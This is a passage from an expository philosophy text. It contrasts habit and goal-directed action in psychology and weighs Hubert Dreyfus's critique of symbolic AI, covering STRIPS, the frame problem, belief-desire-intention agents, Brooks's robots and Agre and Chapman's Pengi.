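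*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found that more repetition didn't increase habitual responding. It did make people report that their responses felt more automatic, and those who reported this tended to make more slips. The paper suggests that habits may take weeks or months to form, so a few laboratory sessions may be too little. It also notes that researchers haven't always reproduced the effect of long training in rats.

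Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits. Someone who has eaten a lot of chocolate may still want a little more, so she may keep pressing for it out of desire rather than habit.

Changing what an action leads to doesn't solve the problem, as *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López et al., 2025) reports. In this test, responding prevents a reward that would otherwise come. But even a model-free agent can pass it fairly soon, because each response now goes unrewarded and each pause is rewarded. Devaluation without feedback separates model-free from model-based agents much better.

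Experiments that limit people's time to respond have produced clearer signs of habit. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people which of four keys to press for each of four symbols, then swapped some of the keys. Even people who had practised for days pressed the new keys when they had plenty of time, but they often pressed the old ones when they had to answer within about half a second. People with little practice tended not to make this mistake. The practised people had formed a habit, but slower processes normally corrected it before they pressed a key.

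Experiments can also test habits formed in ordinary life. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. They ate less of the stale than of the fresh when they were in a meeting room or had to use their non-dominant hand. The researchers didn't assign people their habits, so regular popcorn eaters may differ from other people in other ways. But the study suggests that familiar surroundings can make people act without much regard for what they will get.

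### Stuart Dreyfus on learning without a model

Skilled coping is hard to place in this scheme because it is quick like a habit yet changes with the circumstances like goal-directed action. Stuart Dreyfus placed it firmly on the model-free side in a 2004 paper, "Totally Model-Free Learned Skillful Coping". In *Mind over Machine*, he and his brother had guessed that an expert compares the present situation with a library of remembered ones. Dreyfus (2010), in *Neuroscience and operations research*, explains that his account no longer needs the library, because experience adjusts connections in the brain that then lead directly from a situation to a response.

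His account uses a form of learning with two parts. The *critic* estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation onwards, and the *actor* selects a response. Suppose a driver enters a bend too fast, which the critic rates poorly, and happens to ease off. The car steadies, and the critic rates the new situation more highly. This improvement strengthens her tendency to ease off in such situations, even though she hasn't reached her destination and never predicted what easing off would do. Hubert Dreyfus relied on simulations of this kind when he argued that a learner can develop a sense of how well it is doing without representing its goal. But the critic learns to predict a particular reward, so the simulations don't explain where a person's standard of success comes from.

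*System 0* (Dreyfus, 2014) applies the account to a baseball fielder. As the fielder runs for a high ball, he adjusts his speed and direction to the angle at which he sees it, without calculating where it will land. If the ball is going too far for him to catch, his *perspective* changes, and he starts to respond to the wall, the score and the runners on base. Stuart Dreyfus thinks the fielder has learned this change too, and the whole episode is model-free. He notes that neuroscientists reserve the word "habit" for behaviour without a perspective, so on his view skilled coping is model-free but not habit. He concludes that explanations of familiar skilled behaviour in terms of belief systems are "fictions".

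The evidence he cites does not establish this. He mentions people with amnesia who learned to read mirror-reversed text, and people with Parkinson's disease who lost skills but kept their memory for facts. Like H.M.'s mirror tracing, these cases suggest that a skill doesn't depend on memories a person could report, but it may still depend on a model she can't put into words. He also cites a study in which people learned a simplified form of Japanese chess over 15 weeks. As they improved, their caudate nucleus became more active when they chose moves quickly. This fits his account less well than he thinks, because goal-directed lever pressing in rats depends on a corresponding region.

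His "perspective" also fills much of the role that others give to desire. He lists "goal" and "task" among its other names, and he admits that nobody had explained in detail how it interacts with the rest of the system. Suppose a long ball is drifting out of play late in a level game, and catching it would let a runner score the winning run. The catch has lost its value, and a good fielder lets the ball drop. As with the tennis player who lets the ball go when her opponent falls, a trained response would explain this as well as a desire to win would. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when the fielder has a goal he has never practised under.

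Stuart Dreyfus says that the procedural system did not evolve to adapt at once when the world changes in a way that makes learned responses inappropriate, and that people need memory or reasoning for this. A driver in a simulator who is told for the first time to spin the car should therefore keep lifting her foot until she thinks about it or relearns the response. This prediction makes his version of the objection easier to test than his brother's, because the simulator case is in effect a devaluation experiment. It also means that whenever a skilled person adjusts at once to a new aim, he has to attribute the adjustment to something other than her coping.

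### Railton on fluent agency

Peter Railton agrees that people often act well without deliberating, but in "Practical Competence and Fluent Agency" (in *Reasons for Action*, edited by Sobel and Wall, 2009) he argues that fluent, unreflective action can still be a response to reasons. On his view, what a person believes and what she cares about can guide her without her consulting either.

Railton (2021), in *Normative Guidance, Evaluative Guidance, and Skill*, begins with a teacher who is late for class and composes her lecture while cycling there. Automatic routines alone don't seem enough to explain skilled action, because top athletes and musicians improvise effectively under great time pressure. Even if they do it by rearranging routines, something has to choose and order those routines intelligently. Railton draws on a view from cognitive science that skilled people have implicit models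 of situations and actions. These models simulate what an action would lead to, guide behaviour accordingly, and change when the results differ from the prediction.

Railton takes one version of this idea from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who imagines a mountain biker's model as a diagram of causes. Pedal pressure and the rider's weight distribution lead to a certain speed and path, given the slope and the surface. The rider can consciously consult part of this model, so a warning about loose gravel can change how she takes the next corner. Birch thinks the model also contains a standard of correct performance, and that departing from it feels wrong. Railton thinks evaluation is more basic than any such standard, because a rider who could only match a standard would have trouble explaining her best improvisations.

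But improvisation doesn't refute Stuart Dreyfus. A network that has learned from thousands of corners will respond sensibly to a new corner that resembles them, without simulating anything. Railton needs cases in which people respond quickly to a changed outcome or aim, and there is some evidence of these. In an experiment that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, people choose between two pictures. Each picture usually leads to its own second stage, where they may win money, but sometimes it leads to the other picture's stage. Someone who wins after an unusual transition should switch pictures, because the other picture is more likely to take her back to the winning stage. A purely model-free learner would repeat the choice that had just won. Most people mix the two patterns, and a distracting task makes their choices more model-free. But in 2015 Marcos Economides and colleagues found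 that distraction no longer had this effect once people had practised the main task.

If practice can make model-based choice nearly effortless, the lack of deliberation in skilled action isn't evidence that it is model-free. Pressing keys in a laboratory is very different from cycling in traffic, but the result removes a step that Stuart Dreyfus's argument needs. An agent can also be flexible without simulating each step. It can store how often an action eventually leads to each outcome, and multiply these figures by the outcomes' current values. Such an agent would respond at once when food lost its value, but it would need new experience if a familiar route no longer led to the food. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people, too, adjust better to changed rewards than to changed routes.

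It is less clear whether an implicit model counts as a belief. It is meant to match the world and changes when a prediction fails, so it has a belief's direction of fit. But a driver may press newly repaired brakes too hard the first time, even though the mechanic has told her they are sharper. Her belief changed when she heard this, but the model guiding her foot changed only after she used the pedal. Railton's account is more convincing for choices that a warning can change, such as how to take a corner, than for how hard a foot presses.

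Railton (2014) makes a similar case about moral intuition in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, arguing that intuitions come from a flexible learning system, not from fixed reactions triggered by a situation. Railton (2017) extends a model-based picture of learning to morality. The psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) replies that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions, and he uses the distinction between model-based and model-free learning to explain why. His warning also applies to physical skills. A response that has been rewarded for years may still feel right after the conditions that made it right have gone.

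In a 2022 review, Yue Du, John Krakauer and Adrian Haith suggested that some of the computations within a skill may become habitual while others remain flexible. This would fit both Hardwick's results and the expert driver. If she were told to spin the car, she might lift her foot out of habit when the bend came up suddenly, but act on her new aim and keep it down when she had two seconds to prepare.

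## Dreyfus's case against symbolic artificial intelligence

The architectural reading of the belief-desire model holds that a driver has separately stored beliefs and desires. This is hard to check in a person, but engineers can build a machine that stores them separately. A team at the Stanford Research Institute built one between 1966 and 1972, a robot called Shakey. It was an early success of symbolic artificial intelligence, which applies explicit rules to stored symbols for facts and goals. Hubert Dreyfus had argued since 1965 that this approach would eventually fail, for reasons he drew from Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and the later Wittgenstein.

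### A robot that plans

Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera that shook when it moved. It found its way between rooms and pushed boxes around. According to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey*, it was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions.

A program called STRIPS worked out what the robot should do. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) gave the program a list of sentences in logic that described the world, another sentence that stated the goal, and a description of each action the robot could take, which they called an operator. Each description listed the preconditions for using the operator, the sentences to delete afterwards, and the sentences to add.

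In a simplified version of their example, the robot is at place *a*, a box is at *b*, and the goal is for the box to be at *k*. One operator moves the robot from place to place. The other pushes a box, and its precondition is that the robot and the box start in the same place.

1. STRIPS tries to prove from its facts that the box is at *k*, and fails.
2. It looks for an operator that would add the missing sentence, and finds "push the box to *k*".
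3. The box is at *b*, so the robot has to be at *b* to push it. This becomes a subgoal.
4. "Go from *a* to *b*" would achieve the subgoal, and the robot can do it now because it is at *a*.
5. STRIPS works out what the facts would be after that move. It deletes "the robot is at *a*" and adds "the robot is at *b*".
6. The robot could now push the box, so STRIPS works out the result of pushing it to *k*. It can then prove the goal, and the plan is complete.

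| Stage of the plan | Robot | Box | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *a* | *b* | open |
| After "go from *a* to *b*" | *b* | *b* | open |
| After "push the box from *b* to *k*" | *k* | *k* | open |

The list of facts corresponds to belief, the goal to desire and the search to deliberation. The engineers could change the goal without changing the facts, and STRIPS would then produce a different plan at once, much as a goal-directed rat stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Shakey's goal was cruder than a person's desires, since it had no strength and did not compete with other goals.

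When the robot carried out a plan, the world often differed from what STRIPS had predicted. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) explains that an exact match was unnecessary because most facts don't affect whether a plan succeeds. A second program therefore worked out which facts had to be true at each stage for the rest of the plan to work. Before the push, the robot and the box had to be at *b*, but it didn't matter whether the door was open. After each step the program checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the robot could go straight to the last step, and so on back through the plan. If a visitor had already pushed the box to *k*, the robot would stop.

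Shakey could pick out relevant facts, but only from those its designers had mentioned in the operators. If someone had left a glass of water on the box, the robot would have pushed the box anyway.

### The symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first symbolic programs in the 1950s. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they set out their view that all intelligence works by manipulating symbols. They defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can combine with others into larger expressions. An expression designates an object if a system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Shakey's sentence about the box designated the box because the robot went wherever the sentence placed it.

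Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, quote the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means ..." "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that one could organise any large enough symbol system to be intelligent. The hypothesis turns the architectural reading into a claim about every possible intelligent agent.

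Newell and Simon offered the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical hypothesis, and wrote that the main evidence for it was the absence of any specific alternative. Hubert Dreyfus called this the "what else could it be" defence. The argument was reasonable while there were no rivals, but it would lose its force once somebody described another way to produce intelligent behaviour.

### Four assumptions

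Dreyfus encountered symbolic AI while teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where students told him that computers had made his philosophy courses obsolete. The RAND Corporation then hired him to assess the work of Newell and Simon. Philip Brey recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus: Humans Versus Computers* (2001) that RAND published his hostile report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that researchers remained optimistic after repeated disappointments because they relied on four assumptions.

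The *biological* assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as its on-off switches. Dreyfus replied that although a neuron either fires or doesn't, the brain may also use continuous quantities, such as the rate and timing of firing. This assumption is the least important of the four, because Newell and Simon allowed that brains and computers could run the same kind of symbol system on entirely different hardware.

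The *psychological* assumption is that people think by applying formal rules to symbols, whether or not they are aware of it. Newell and Simon had compared their programs' steps with transcripts of people solving problems aloud. Dreyfus objected that the match was only partial, and that Newell and Simon had no independent reason to suppose the remaining steps were unconscious rule-following.

An engineer who doesn't care how people think can drop the psychological assumption and keep only the *epistemological* one, that context-free rules could express everything people understand. Dreyfus answered that a formula can describe a behaviour without producing it, as planets move in accordance with differential equations without solving them. A complete physical description of a cyclist could therefore contain no rules that amount to knowing how to ride.

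This distinction is sound, but it leaves Dreyfus with a problem that Bernard Williams pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 1973. Dreyfus admitted that people are physical systems and that someone might one day build an artificial organism. Williams saw no reason in principle why a digital computer could not simulate such an organism if we understood it well enough to build it. Dreyfus can accept this, because the symbols in a simulated brain might stand for electrical charges instead of boxes and doors, and he later denied that computers simulating networks of neurons count as physical symbol systems. But his argument then covers only what computers can't do by storing facts about the world as sentences.

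Finally, the *ontological* assumption is that the world, as far as people can know it, consists of facts that are independent of one another, so a programmer can list them one at a time. Brey notes that the epistemological and psychological assumptions often rest on it. Dreyfus replied with Heidegger's argument that a hammer's usefulness lies in its relations to other things, not in a value added to a bare object. The designers of STRIPS could reply that their program stored relations as well as single facts, but they might never finish listing the relations.

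### Small worlds and stored situations

By 1970 researchers at MIT were avoiding this question by programming "microworlds", artificial domains in which they could list everything. The most impressive program was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. After a user told SHRDLU which blocks she owned, it could correctly answer whether she owned a certain box. But "own" was only a label attached to some of the blocks. The program had no information about buying, lending or stealing, which give the word its meaning outside the microworld.

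The researchers hoped to make microworlds gradually more realistic and then join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus reply that the worlds of business or the theatre make sense only to people who already share the ordinary concerns of everyday life, so they are not self-contained parts from which everyday life could be assembled. A theatre ticket, for example, involves money, queues, seats, evenings out and the wish to avoid embarrassment in front of a friend.

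Winograd came to agree that there was a problem. The Dreyfus brothers report that he "lost faith" in AI, taught Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford, and stressed how hard it was to formalise the common sense that decides which strategies are relevant. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which drew on Heidegger to propose a different approach to designing software. His change of mind is some evidence of the problem, because he knew better than any philosopher what SHRDLU could do, but it doesn't show that nobody else could have extended the program.

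Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, proposed in 1973 that a machine could store knowledge of everyday life in *frames*. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and has slots for the details. The machine fills each slot with a default, such as a cake, unless it has other information. Minsky discussed a story in which Jane, invited to Jack's party, wonders whether he would like a kite, then goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. A reader sees at once that she has no money for a present. To draw the same conclusion, a program needs its frame for parties to lead it to presents, shops, money and piggy banks, and to the fact that coins rattle.

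Roger Schank's *scripts* added a typical order of events. In his restaurant script, a customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Given only that a man ordered a hamburger and later paid, a program with this script could answer that he had probably eaten it. Dreyfus pointed out that the program couldn't determine whether the waitress had walked to the table forwards or backwards, or whether the man had put the food in his mouth or his ear. He thought that if the program had to answer "I don't know" to such questions, we would suspect that its correct answers didn't come from understanding.

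The conclusion is too strong, since a person can understand part of a subject and be ignorant of the rest. But no one who understands restaurants is ignorant of these things, and nobody had thought to write them down. Programmers could add a sentence about ears when the problem arose, but Dreyfus could always find another omission. He saw a precedent in Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, who had also tried to spell out the expectations involved in experiencing ordinary objects. At seventy-five, Husserl called himself a perpetual beginner and his project an "infinite task".

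### The regress of relevance

Finding the fact that matters gets harder as the list of facts grows. Dreyfus illustrated this with someone betting on a horse race. A program could weigh the usual considerations, such as the age of the horses and the past results of the jockeys. The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a set of lecture notes, gives a version in which one jockey is allergic to goldenrod and the plant is growing beside the track. A human bettor who knew both facts might well see that they mattered and bet on another jockey, but a program could do this only if its programmer had foreseen that a weed could affect a race.

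An obvious remedy is to give the program rules about which facts are relevant to what. Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress.

1. Acting intelligently requires using the facts that matter in the present situation.
2. Which facts matter depends on the context. Taking a cup from a cupboard matters to a robot making tea because it can now fill the cup, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard because it has exposed the shelf.
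3. A symbolic program therefore has to identify the context before it can select the facts. With Minsky's frames, it has to retrieve the right frame.
4. It can identify the context only from some of the features in front of it, and it has to select these features as relevant too.
5. That selection depends on a wider context, which the program also has to identify, and so on without end.
6. People avoid the regress because they are never outside every context. They are already involved in a situation, and it is already clear to them what matters.

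This argument resembles Ryle's regress about knowing how, and Stanley and Williamson's reply to Ryle, that people can apply knowledge automatically, works here too. A programmer can make a program start in a fixed context, or respond to certain features without consulting a further rule about whether they are relevant. Every working program does this. STRIPS, for example, applied its logic without first running a step to select which logic to use.

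Dreyfus can answer that any such starting point will suit some situations and not others. That is true, but the program can still begin, and the difficulty is finding a starting point that works well enough. Williams made a related criticism. Dreyfus followed Wittgenstein in saying that the regress stops at certain facts about human life, because people simply go on in some ways and not others. Williams replied that these facts may themselves have an explanation. Until someone shows why they can't be explained, it is unclear why we could not build them into a machine.

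The regress does show that an agent's sense of relevance cannot consist entirely of explicit rules. Something has to select facts without first consulting another stored fact. This constrains the architectural reading but doesn't count against the causal reading, since Davidson never claimed that people find the relevant belief by searching a list.

According to Williams, Dreyfus's 1972 book tried to show on general grounds that researchers in symbolic AI could not succeed. Twenty years later, in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he conceded that nobody had proved this, and claimed only that symbolic AI was a research programme that had reached a dead end. He also acknowledged a gap in his earlier argument. He had thought that common sense consists largely of skills, but could not rule out that a program might represent these skills as facts and rules. He found an answer in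 Stuart Dreyfus's account of skill, according to which experts need not use the rules they learned as beginners. Hubert wrote that supposing they must is like supposing that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. The comparison makes it unreasonable to assume that experts still use the rules, but we would need evidence about how experts work to show that they don't.

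### The frame problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had discovered a more precise difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem (the name has nothing to do with Minsky's frames). In the narrow sense, the problem is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged. If we give a logical system only the rules that painting a box changes its colour and that moving it changes its position, the system cannot infer that a box we have painted blue is still blue after we move it, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving a box also changes its colour.

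We could add a statement that moving a box doesn't change its colour, and another for every other action and fact that the action doesn't change. With 20 actions and 50 facts that can change, we would need up to 20 × 50 = 1,000 of these statements, nearly all of them too obvious for anyone to say.

STRIPS avoided the problem by adopting the convention that an operator changes only what its two lists mention. When the robot goes from *a* to *b*, the program leaves the sentence about the box alone, without having to prove that the box hasn't moved. But if the program has inferred that two boxes are next to each other and the robot pushes one away, the program must also delete that inference. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with this by recording which basic facts each inference depended on, but they later described their solution to the frame problem as "vague and flawed" and noted that others took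 many years to make the idea precise.

Logicians first tried to state a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, but this proved difficult. In a 1987 example by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a man. Some logics with such a rule allowed the conclusion that the gun had become unloaded for no reason during the wait, because the man could then stay alive, which meant one less change at the end.

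Raymond Reiter found a neater solution in 1991. Instead of writing a statement for each pair of an action and a fact, he wrote one for each fact. It lists everything that can make the fact true or false:

F is true after an action ⇔ the action makes F true, or F was true before and the action does not make F false

For example, the box is at *k* after an action if and only if the robot has just pushed it there, or it was at *k* already and the robot has not pushed it anywhere else. With 50 facts we need 50 such statements, which logicians call successor-state axioms, instead of the 1,000. These axioms work only if we list every action that can change each fact. If we forget that the robot could drop the box into a pot of paint, the axiom for colour will wrongly imply that the box stays the same colour when this happens.

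The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the narrow problem as more or less solved. Simultaneous actions and indirect effects add complications, but these no longer seem a serious obstacle to people who work with logic.

### Why relevance is a different problem

Philosophers use "frame problem" in a wider sense for the relevance problem, which is how an agent finds what matters now among all it knows without examining everything. Reiter's axioms don't solve this. They let a program work out whether a fact will still be true after an action, but not which facts are worth asking about. Somebody must also have chosen the 50 facts already. The bettor's difficulty doesn't involve change, since both the allergy and the goldenrod were there from the start. Drew McDermott and Hayes therefore had good grounds for their protest, reported in the encyclopedia article *Frame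 Problem*, that philosophers had attached unrelated worries to their technical term.

Fast search doesn't solve the wide problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can, in a fraction of a second, find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. But someone first has to think of searching for those two words together. A betting program that searched for "allergy" and "goldenrod" would find the connection immediately, but nothing would lead it to try that pair before millions of others.

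Even Jerry Fodor, whose language of thought is the best-known version of the architectural reading, agreed with Dreyfus that the frame problem was serious. Fodor wrote that it "goes as deep as the analysis of rationality". He compared forming beliefs to testing a theory in science, where a discovery in one field can unexpectedly bear on another, so nobody can say in advance what might be relevant. His agreement shows that one can take the problem seriously without accepting anything in Heidegger. But the two drew different conclusions, and the frame problem alone doesn't settle which is right. Fodor kept the stored sentences and concluded that nobody understood how thinking uses them, whereas Dreyfus concluded that people don't normally rely on stored sentences.

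McDermott gave the most sensible reply to both of them, which was that people are bad at this too. They forget that there was a spoon in the cup, and novice chess players overlook consequences they have enough information to foresee. A program could follow a "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts it has reason to think have changed and leaving the others alone. It would sometimes be wrong, as people are. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to choose the limits of the search. McDermott claims that people use fallible shortcuts but doesn't identify them.

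Fodor is right that McDermott's reply is incomplete, but it does change what a machine has to achieve. The machine has to notice goldenrod about as often as a bettor does, rather than consider everything that might be relevant, and we can't learn how hard that is from an argument about a regress. The results at the time were discouraging. According to University of Houston lecture notes, Douglas Lenat, who led a large project to encode common sense, tried to write explicit rules of relevance and failed after more than 1,000. Minsky had predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, but in 1982 he called it one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken.

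### The early replies

Few early replies to Dreyfus discussed relevance. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) made fun of an argument that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right to reject this argument. By the late 1980s, Russell Andersson had built a robot at Bell Laboratories that could play against people.

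Dreyfus's 1965 report emphasized how badly computers played chess, citing a program that lost to a ten-year-old. In 1967 he lost a well-known game to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. He protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said that computers could not play chess.

Computer chess did not test Dreyfus's claims about common sense, because a programmer can list every fact that matters in chess. It was more damaging to his claim that good players "zero in" on a promising part of the board before they count out moves, and that programs would not get far by counting alone. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. Williams had already pointed out this weakness in 1973. He argued that some of the abilities Dreyfus described, such as telling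 the essential from the inessential, are part of what solving a problem means, so saying that machines lack them proves nothing. Others, such as the experience of seeing a position suddenly organise itself, may be how people solve problems without being necessary for a machine.

In a 1996 review of the 1992 edition, McCarthy complained that Dreyfus had declared symbolic AI a failure without claiming to have read much of its recent literature. Logicians had meanwhile developed ways to draw conclusions by default and withdraw them when new information arrived, which they needed for the frame problem. McCarthy had a point, since a critic who says that a field has stopped making progress should know its recent work. But the work he had in mind mostly provided ways to state exceptions to a rule, without showing how a program could recognise an exception that nobody had stated.

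Newell, one of Dreyfus's main targets, was fairer to him than most. He wrote in a history of the field that Dreyfus objected centrally to breaking up the context of human action into separate elements, and that the published replies "have simply not engaged this issue".

### Software that commits itself to a plan

Some researchers responded more constructively by changing the design. The only thing STRIPS had between its goals and its next search for a plan was a preference for keeping an old plan when it could. Its designers adopted this preference because they assumed that making a new plan took a lot of computation. In the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a fuller theory of *belief-desire-intention* agents, programs that also store intentions, an idea they took from Bratman's theory of intention.

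A typical program of this kind has a library of ready-made plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it and what the program must believe for the plan to apply. When an event occurs, the program finds the plans that fit, adopts one as an intention, and carries out one step before checking for new events. Engineers used an early version to diagnose faults in the space shuttle's thrusters, and a later one to help sequence aircraft landing at Sydney airport.

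Rao and Georgeff distinguished several degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, while a single-minded one also gives up if it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent gives up when it no longer has the goal. If all three were on their way to collect a parcel and learned that nobody wanted it any more, only the open-minded agent would turn back.

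In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how firmly an agent should commit to its plans in a simulated world where opportunities to score points appeared and disappeared. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, and cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents scored better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering, but the cautious agents did better when it changed quickly.

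This design offers a practical answer to what Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". An agent can stop because it has made up its mind, and a designer can measure how often it should think again. The design also makes the belief-desire model less vulnerable to the objection that nobody has time to deliberate before every movement, because such an agent mostly follows a plan it already has.

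It helps much less in deciding what the agent should think about. A betting agent that has decided to back the allergic jockey will change its mind only if one of its plans lists goldenrod, or a broader condition that includes it, as a reason to reconsider. If its designer left this out, making the agent more cautious will only make it check the same list more often.

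## Machines and brain models built without stored plans

An agent that stores plans can reconsider one only for the reasons its designer listed. In the mid-1980s a few researchers, several of them at MIT, began to build machines with no stored plans and little or no stored description of the world. Such a machine still has to keep track of its surroundings and bring about some results rather than others, so something in it must serve the functions of belief and desire. It also has to cope when something its designer didn't anticipate becomes relevant.

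### Robots that use the world as their model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought symbolic AI was wrong to start with reasoning. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could sense their surroundings and move about in them, and very little time after that to produce reasoning. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part. He also thought a robot didn't need an internal description of its surroundings because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date, and the robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

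Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could produce behaviour by itself. In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. A second layer chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third steered the robot towards distant places. A new layer could block a message in the existing network (*inhibit* it) or replace it with a message of its own (*suppress* it). Either effect wore off in about a tenth of a second unless the new layer kept sending messages.

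A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, gave the arm 15 separate behaviours.

1. Herbert avoids obstacles and follows walls until its laser scanner picks up a shape like a can.
2. The scanner's layer drives the wheels until the arm is lined up with the can. It sends no message to the arm.
3. The arm's behaviours monitor the wheels. When the wheels stop turning, the arm starts to search.
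4. Sensors on the hand guide it until it has one finger on each side of the can.
5. The can interrupts an infrared beam between the fingers, which makes the hand close. The arm then pulls back.

If someone put a can into Herbert's hand, the robot took it in the same way. Nothing in Herbert recorded where the cans were or that it was supposed to collect them. It had current sensor readings in place of beliefs and wiring in place of a desire for cans. An observer could still say Herbert wanted cans, as the interpretive reading of the belief-desire model allows. But if its owners stopped wanting cans, Herbert would go on collecting them until somebody rewired it, like the rats that kept pressing for a food they had learned to reject.

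Another of Brooks's robots, Toto, fits the belief-desire model much better. Whenever Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, one of its behaviours began to stand for that place and formed links with the behaviours for neighbouring places. When a person chose a destination by pressing a button, activity spread from the destination through the links and steered the robot there from wherever it was. Toto therefore had a lasting record of the building that could be wrong, and a goal that could change while the record stayed the same, although no central program read the map or wrote out a route. In 1991 Brooks wrote that he had never ruled out partial models of the world, only traditional symbolic descriptions and explicit representations of goals. Toto's destination, however, looks close to an explicit representation of a goal.

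The cognitive scientist David Kirsh doubted that Brooks's approach would scale up. In "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991), he agreed that a creature can manage without concepts when what it senses from its current position is enough to determine what it should do. But people also predict what others will do, take precautions against dangers they can't yet perceive, and follow recipes written by someone who has never seen their kitchen. Concepts help with these tasks because they let people recognise the same thing in very different circumstances and apply what they already know about it. The designer of a creature without concepts would have to keep adding responses for new combinations of sensations.

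Brooks's own list of unsolved problems gives Kirsh some support, since it includes how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate and how to build new ones automatically. When critics complained about what his robots couldn't do, Brooks replied that nobody blames a medical diagnosis program for being unable to climb mountains. That is a fair defence of one robot, but it doesn't defend his broader claim to have found the foundation of intelligence in general.

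Later robots had mixed results. Brooks and Daniel Dennett took part in a project to build Cog, a humanoid robot meant to learn to speak and handle objects. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*, reports that Cog achieved none of its goals and was already in a museum. Dennett told him that progress had only been slower than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company Brooks co-founded, did much better. The first model, in 2002, cleaned floors well enough without a map. But from 2015 the company's more expensive models built maps, which helped them avoid missing areas or cleaning them twice.

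### Representing things by the part they play

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, chose the video game Pengo to study activity that leaves little time to plan. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program whose play looks planned although it has no explicit model of the game's world.

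Pengi registers whichever bee is chasing the penguin as "the bee that is chasing me", whereas a planner such as STRIPS would name every bee and record its position. If a different bee takes over the chase, Pengi responds in the same way without working out which bee it is. Agre called this *deictic* representation, after words such as "this" and "here" whose reference depends on the speaker's situation. He compared it to Heidegger's readiness-to-hand, in which people encounter things through their uses.

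In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) used a simpler program, Blockhead, to show how the method works. Blockhead copies a stack of lettered blocks. It gets information about the scene only through a few visual markers, which it can move.

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the block resting on the table, and then moves it right until there are no more stacks. The marker is now at the bottom of the stack to copy.
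2. It reads the letter there and puts a second marker on a spare block with the same letter.
3. It moves a third marker from the spare block to the top of that pile. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is on top of the spare block, so Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again.
4. Once the spare block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy and moves the first marker up one block. It stops when that marker is over empty space.

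Chapman ran Blockhead on a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Its decision circuit had only 152 gates, yet Blockhead acted correctly in every arrangement. It could do this because it recorded only that something was in the way, not which blocks. A program that described every block would treat countless situations as different even though they called for the same move.

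The markers function partly as beliefs do, because their positions carry information from one moment to the next. This is why Chapman denied that Pengi, which uses the same kind of markers, merely reacts to what is in front of it. Blockhead's goal is partly outside the program, in the stack it copies. We could make it spell another word by giving it another stack, but we would have to change the circuit to make it build the word upside down.

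Agre and Chapman did not deny that people use plans. *What are plans for?* (1988) contrasts a plan that an agent executes like a program with one it uses like instructions from another person. Someone following directions to a house has to work out which building counts as "the old mill". The directions can be short because she can work out what they leave unsaid. This account seems right about people, but it takes for granted the ability to see how an instruction applies, which Pengi lacked.

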